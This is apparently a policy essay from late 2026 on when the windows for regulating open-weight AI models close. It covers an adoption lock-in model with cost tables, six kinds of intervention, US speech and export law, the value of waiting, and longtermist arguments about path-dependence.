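Arthur's model of competing technologies can show how a window closes gradually. With the numbers used earlier, each person values their favourite option 10 points more than the other, and each existing user of an option adds 2 points to its value. Once A leads by more than 5 users, every newcomer chooses it. A government could then pay each newcomer just enough to choose B instead.

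When A leads by 20, its extra users are worth 40 points. A newcomer who prefers B needs a payment of 30 to choose it, and one who prefers A needs 50, so the average is 40, or twice the lead. Each payment cuts the lead by one, which makes the next newcomer slightly cheaper to persuade. The average total cost of reducing a lead of *L* to 5 is:

2*L* + 2(*L* − 1) + … + 2 × 6 = *L*(*L* + 1) − 30

| A's lead | Newcomers to pay | Average total cost |
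|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 80 |
| 20 | 15 | 390 |
| 50 | 45 | 2,520 |
| 100 | 95 | 10,070 |

A lead of 50 costs more than six times as much to undo as a lead of 20, because the government has to pay more people and pay each of them more. Even then, the payments only reopen the contest, since A still wins 11 times out of 12 with a lead of 5. Bringing the two options level would cost about 40 points more, since people who prefer B no longer need any payment.

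The window closes when acting would cost more than the government is willing to spend. With a budget of 1,000 points, the government could afford to act until A's lead reached 31. Doubling the budget would raise that limit only to 44. Because every newcomer adds one to the lead while the government waits, the extra 1,000 points would keep the window open for just 13 more arrivals.

A new generation of technology can reopen the window. Suppose new AI models make most old adapters, prompts and tests useless, so only a fifth of existing users still add to A's appeal. A lead of 20 then counts as 4, and newcomers go back to choosing their favourites. A lead of 50 counts as 10, and reducing it to 5 would cost 80 instead of 2,520. The cheapest time to promote an alternative may therefore be just after a new generation arrives, before users build up new adapters and habits.

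The history of open model families resembles this second case, because Mistral and Llama both lost their leads when better models arrived. Nobody has measured how much of an old model's ecosystem remains useful with the next one, but the share is probably higher for a bank's security approvals than for a hobbyist's adapters. Releasing a new generation also doesn't withdraw the old weights.

### Six interventions

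The table applies the definition to six kinds of intervention, from those that come before a model exists to those that assume attackers already have it.

| Intervention | What ends its window | Sign to watch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before training | The developer finishes training the model | How many organisations can afford to train one as capable | Open for future models |
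| Tests and staged access before release | Someone publishes, leaks or steals the weights | Whether an equally capable model is already public | Open for unpublished models, closed for the rest |
| Limits on hosting and distribution | People can run the model without any company the government can reach | The hardware needed to run it | Open for the largest models, mostly closed for small ones |
| Limits on large-scale computing and commercial use | Serious misuse needs little computing, or businesses can't afford to replace the model | Computing needed per attack, and time needed to replace a model | Open |
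| Support for safer open models | Developers stay with an old family even when a better one appears | Which families new projects choose | Open |
| Defences that assume spread | An attack comes before the protection is in place | Repair times compared with the frontier lag | Open, but late for some organisations |

### Before the weights are public

A rule that applies before training could require a developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data, protect the weights from theft, or tell the government about a large training run. After training, the developer can still add safeguards, but people who download the weights may be able to remove those safeguards.

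Governments can apply such rules only to developers they can find and influence. Training a leading model takes so many chips that few developers can do it today. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests thresholds for the computing used in training, but warns that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and a grey market in chips is growing faster than the rules against it.

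A fixed threshold can also become outdated. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, and a model first took 10²⁵ operations to train, an equally capable model would take about 10²⁴ a little over three years later. The newer model would fall well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk but be just as dangerous. The European Commission can lower the threshold, so this would close the window only if officials failed to notice in time.

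The EU already imposes duties on developers of models above its threshold. The American framework concerns review before release, not before training, and the government still hadn't published it in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered.

Once a model exists, its developer can release it in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer shares a model more widely only after showing that this is safe. Most models could stay freely available. For a powerful model with clear scientific value, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, as the medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

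Approved downloads are the weaker of these two arrangements, because an approved user can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. A sandbox prevents this unless someone breaks into it, but its owner decides which experiments to allow and must pay for the machines.

Developers can also stage the release of other parts of an AI system. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power, training data, source code, weights and system prompts as separate components of openness. A developer could therefore publish the data documentation that outside researchers need while delaying the release of the weights.

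Tiers need agreed tests, because developers currently judge their own models in different ways. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open R1 had a higher overall score on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks didn't measure that danger. They want government testing institutes to set thresholds and ask developers for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system meets a defined standard.

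Better technical safeguards could eventually let developers publish stronger models. Tampering Attack Resistance is a method for making built-in protections harder to remove, and machine unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping useful skills. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but immature, and they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

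For now, American developers decide for themselves how to stage an open release. An article in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models a terrible idea but argued that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Just Security published a proposal to assess open models individually instead of placing export controls on all of them.

### What American law allows

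A rule that arrives in time can still fail in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Developers publish weights, and researchers study and build on them, much as they do with source code, which supports treating weights as speech. But nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning, and people mostly download weights to run a model. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s did not settle the question.

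If weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, because it would let the government stop publication in advance. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system must reach decisions quickly, allow prompt court review and make the censor prove that a film is unprotected.

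Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever courts eventually decide. Such a law could set clear standards, give officials a deadline and let developers appeal. These protections would also make the law less vulnerable to a change of government, since officials would have less freedom to refuse licences for political reasons. But a deadline that suits developers may be too short for testers to find a subtle danger.

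Export law leaves other gaps. The June 2026 order against Anthropic treated foreign customers' access to its models as an export, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned. Under the regulations, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Claude through an API receives answers, not weights or code.

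Tech Policy Press described the same difficulty. People abroad can use a hosted model while its weights stay in the United States. An open model's weights do leave the country, but export rules have exempted them because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The Commerce Department also isn't enforcing its licence requirement for closed weights. Congress could write a clearer law for either case, but that would take longer than the June order, which took effect within hours.

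### After the weights are public

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban is feasible depends on whom it would cover. The US government could order American developers not to publish, Hugging Face to remove a model, cloud companies to stop hosting it or businesses to stop using it. It would have much less success ordering millions of people to delete their copies. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they apply at the right chokepoints.

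Hosting is one such chokepoint for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. A government could require hosts to check their customers, watch for attacks or refuse to serve certain models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and suggests that policymakers focus instead on the firms that provide access. Rules for hosts would do little about a small model such as Muse Glimmer.

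American rules would also miss hosts abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with Chinese AI companies giving away the weights and selling the services around them. If foreign customers come to rely on Chinese clouds to run Chinese models, American rules will reach fewer hosts.

Limits on computing power work best against misuse that needs a lot of it. A criminal who wants thousands of AI agents to attack companies day and night has to rent or steal many chips, while someone who wants instructions for making a poison may need only a few minutes on a single machine. Chatham House recommends controls on access to inference, the running of trained models. Such controls could stop large-scale attacks long after they had become useless against someone seeking poison instructions.

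Commercial limits lose their force more slowly, because a bank or hospital will usually obey the law even when copies are easy to find. But they become more expensive as businesses build more on a model. The House chairmen estimated that replacing a model can take months, which is expensive but feasible. If agents built on Chinese models ran payroll, customer service and internal security in thousands of firms, a sudden ban could do more damage than the models themselves. In the autumn of 2026, the American proposals for such limits had not been adopted.

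### Safer models and better defences

A government can also encourage people to choose a safer open model. No single event closes this window, since each new generation of models gives developers another reason to compare the options. The window may be closing if new projects keep using an old model family when a clearly better and safer one is available.

Supporters of American open models often make this case in terms of national influence. Just Security published an argument that most governments, universities and start-ups can't train leading models and will build on open ones, so ending American releases would push them towards Chinese models. Brookings went further and called policies that hold back domestic open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. Neither argument shows that an American model would be safer. A government that wanted safety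 could offer computing power only to developers whose models passed independent tests.

Özcan and colleagues suggest another use for public money. Developers who believe in openness could help people adopt existing models well instead of publishing ever more powerful ones. This would suit a school or clinic that needs a reliable assistant more than the latest capability, but not companies trying to keep up with competitors.

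Defences such as faster software repairs, backups and tools that scan downloaded models for hidden flaws remain useful however widely a model has spread. For a particular hospital, though, the window may close on the day of its first serious attack. One scanning tool, Protect AI's Guardian, has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face. The indicator to watch is how quickly organisations repair their systems compared with how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months, so an organisation that takes a year to install an important repair is already too late for some threats.

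### The case against haste

Rules can also lock in a mistake. Suppose a mandatory test costs $2 million. It would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million model but double the cost of a $2 million one. Small developers might give up, and the large companies that remained would have a reason to defend the rule. A test can also become outdated if attackers change their methods while the law still requires developers to test for the old ones.

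The Atlantic Council published a case for regulating how people use AI models instead of the code itself, on the grounds that a ban on Chinese open models could weaken competition in the United States. This approach doesn't burden people who use a model harmlessly. But it works mainly after someone has misused the model, and prosecutors may be unable to reach an attacker in another country.

A simple example shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a class of models is dangerous. If it is, a rule would prevent harm worth 300 points. The rule costs 40 points in either case, so acting now is worth:

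20% × 300 − 40 = 20

Suppose a year's delay would reveal whether the models are dangerous, and the government would then adopt the rule only if they were. If the rule could still prevent all the harm, waiting would be worth 20% × (300 − 40) = 52. If it could prevent only 40% of the harm, waiting would be worth 20% × (120 − 40) = 16. Waiting is better if the later rule could prevent at least 47% of the harm.

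A temporary rule often does better than either choice. Suppose the government drops the rule after a year if the models prove harmless, so that it costs only 10 points in that case. Acting now is then worth 20% × 260 − 80% × 10 = 44, and waiting is better only if at least 87% of the benefit would survive the delay. This calculation illustrates Collingridge's advice about reversible decisions. But laws tend to stay in force. If there were only an even chance that the government would drop the rule, acting now would be worth 32.

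These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the interventions may be needed at different times. A pre-release test loses nearly all its value for a model once the developer publishes it, so the test may be worth requiring while the danger is still uncertain. A ban on commercial use loses value more slowly, so the government has time to look for evidence first.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised the White House for intervening over Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority or clear thresholds, and blamed the lack of proper regulation. Fear of falling behind China is also a weaker reason to wait than it may seem. A Lawfare commentary called it a fallacy that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't, and China has since drafted its own export controls.

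### A warning from July 2025

On 30 July 2025, Özcan and colleagues called for safety requirements for powerful open releases "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Sixteen months later, this warning seems right for individual models but premature for policy as a whole.

Open models have kept getting stronger and closer to closed ones, as predicted. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By early 2026 it put the average lag at four months. It is now too late to set safety requirements for models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

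Governments could still intervene in later releases, as China's draft export controls show. Mistral and Z.ai also chose to delay releasing their weights to allow time for testing. The obstacle to stronger American rules was mostly a lack of political will, which can change.

The warning gave no date or closing event, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong. On 28 October 2026, Vagle similarly wrote that the world was in a "critical window" for regulating weights. If both warnings were right, the window had been open for at least 15 months. That is a reason to ask for more precise claims, but the next warning could still be true, since the models are more capable each time.

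Such warnings can also affect the outcome. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people respond to how they interpret AI and its future as well as to what it does, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. A developer who believes a ban is coming might publish its weights early, while a legislator who hears the same warning might support a testing rule sooner. Jedlička therefore expects AI's path to branch or reverse more often than simple projections suggest.

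### How far ahead could the effects reach?

Most effects of a release rule would last years or perhaps decades. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers whether the effects of choices made this century could last about as long as civilisation. He looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and would change that future's expected value in a predictable direction.

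MacAskill accepts that almost nothing has lasted this way so far, because leaders die, their successors have other values, and new technologies or rivals upset their plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might remove these limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce its constitution, keep copies of the weights in many places, and later reload the original to check that newer systems still had the same goals. Weights are easy to copy, which makes a release irreversible and would also help such a government last.

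A government that secured ten years in office might use them to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

Rules about open weights could affect such a future mainly by changing how many people control powerful AI, but it is hard to say in which direction. Keeping the best models closed might let one company or government gain overwhelming power. Publishing them might prevent that, or it might help a small group cause a disaster that leads frightened voters to accept a much stronger state. A release rule could therefore meet MacAskill's first two conditions and still fail the third.

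Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* gives reasons to expect most effects to fade or cancel out. It first appeared before MacAskill's essay, so it isn't a direct reply. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam. A few historical effects may have lasted much longer, such as the plough's influence on gender roles, but researchers still dispute some of them.

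Thorstad also argues that when an effect does last, people can rarely tell in advance whether it will be good or bad. He uses a formula for how much weight to give an uncertain forecast:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's errors ÷ variance of the plausible outcomes)

Suppose someone who starts out neutral receives a forecast that a release rule will improve the distant future by 100 points. If the forecast's typical error is three times the usual spread of outcomes, its error variance is nine times the variance of outcomes. The forecast then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, and the expected benefit falls to 10 points. If the typical error is ten times the spread, the expected benefit falls to about 1 point.

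MacAskill responds to the historical evidence by arguing that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on history, but it doesn't help predict the direction of a particular rule's effects.

Thorstad accepts that some projects may avoid these problems, such as the Space Guard Survey, which cost $70 million and mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Such an asteroid could kill a vast number of people, and finding it early would probably help. The long-term case for any particular rule on open weights is much less clear, so a government would do better to justify the rule by the attacks it could prevent in the next few years.
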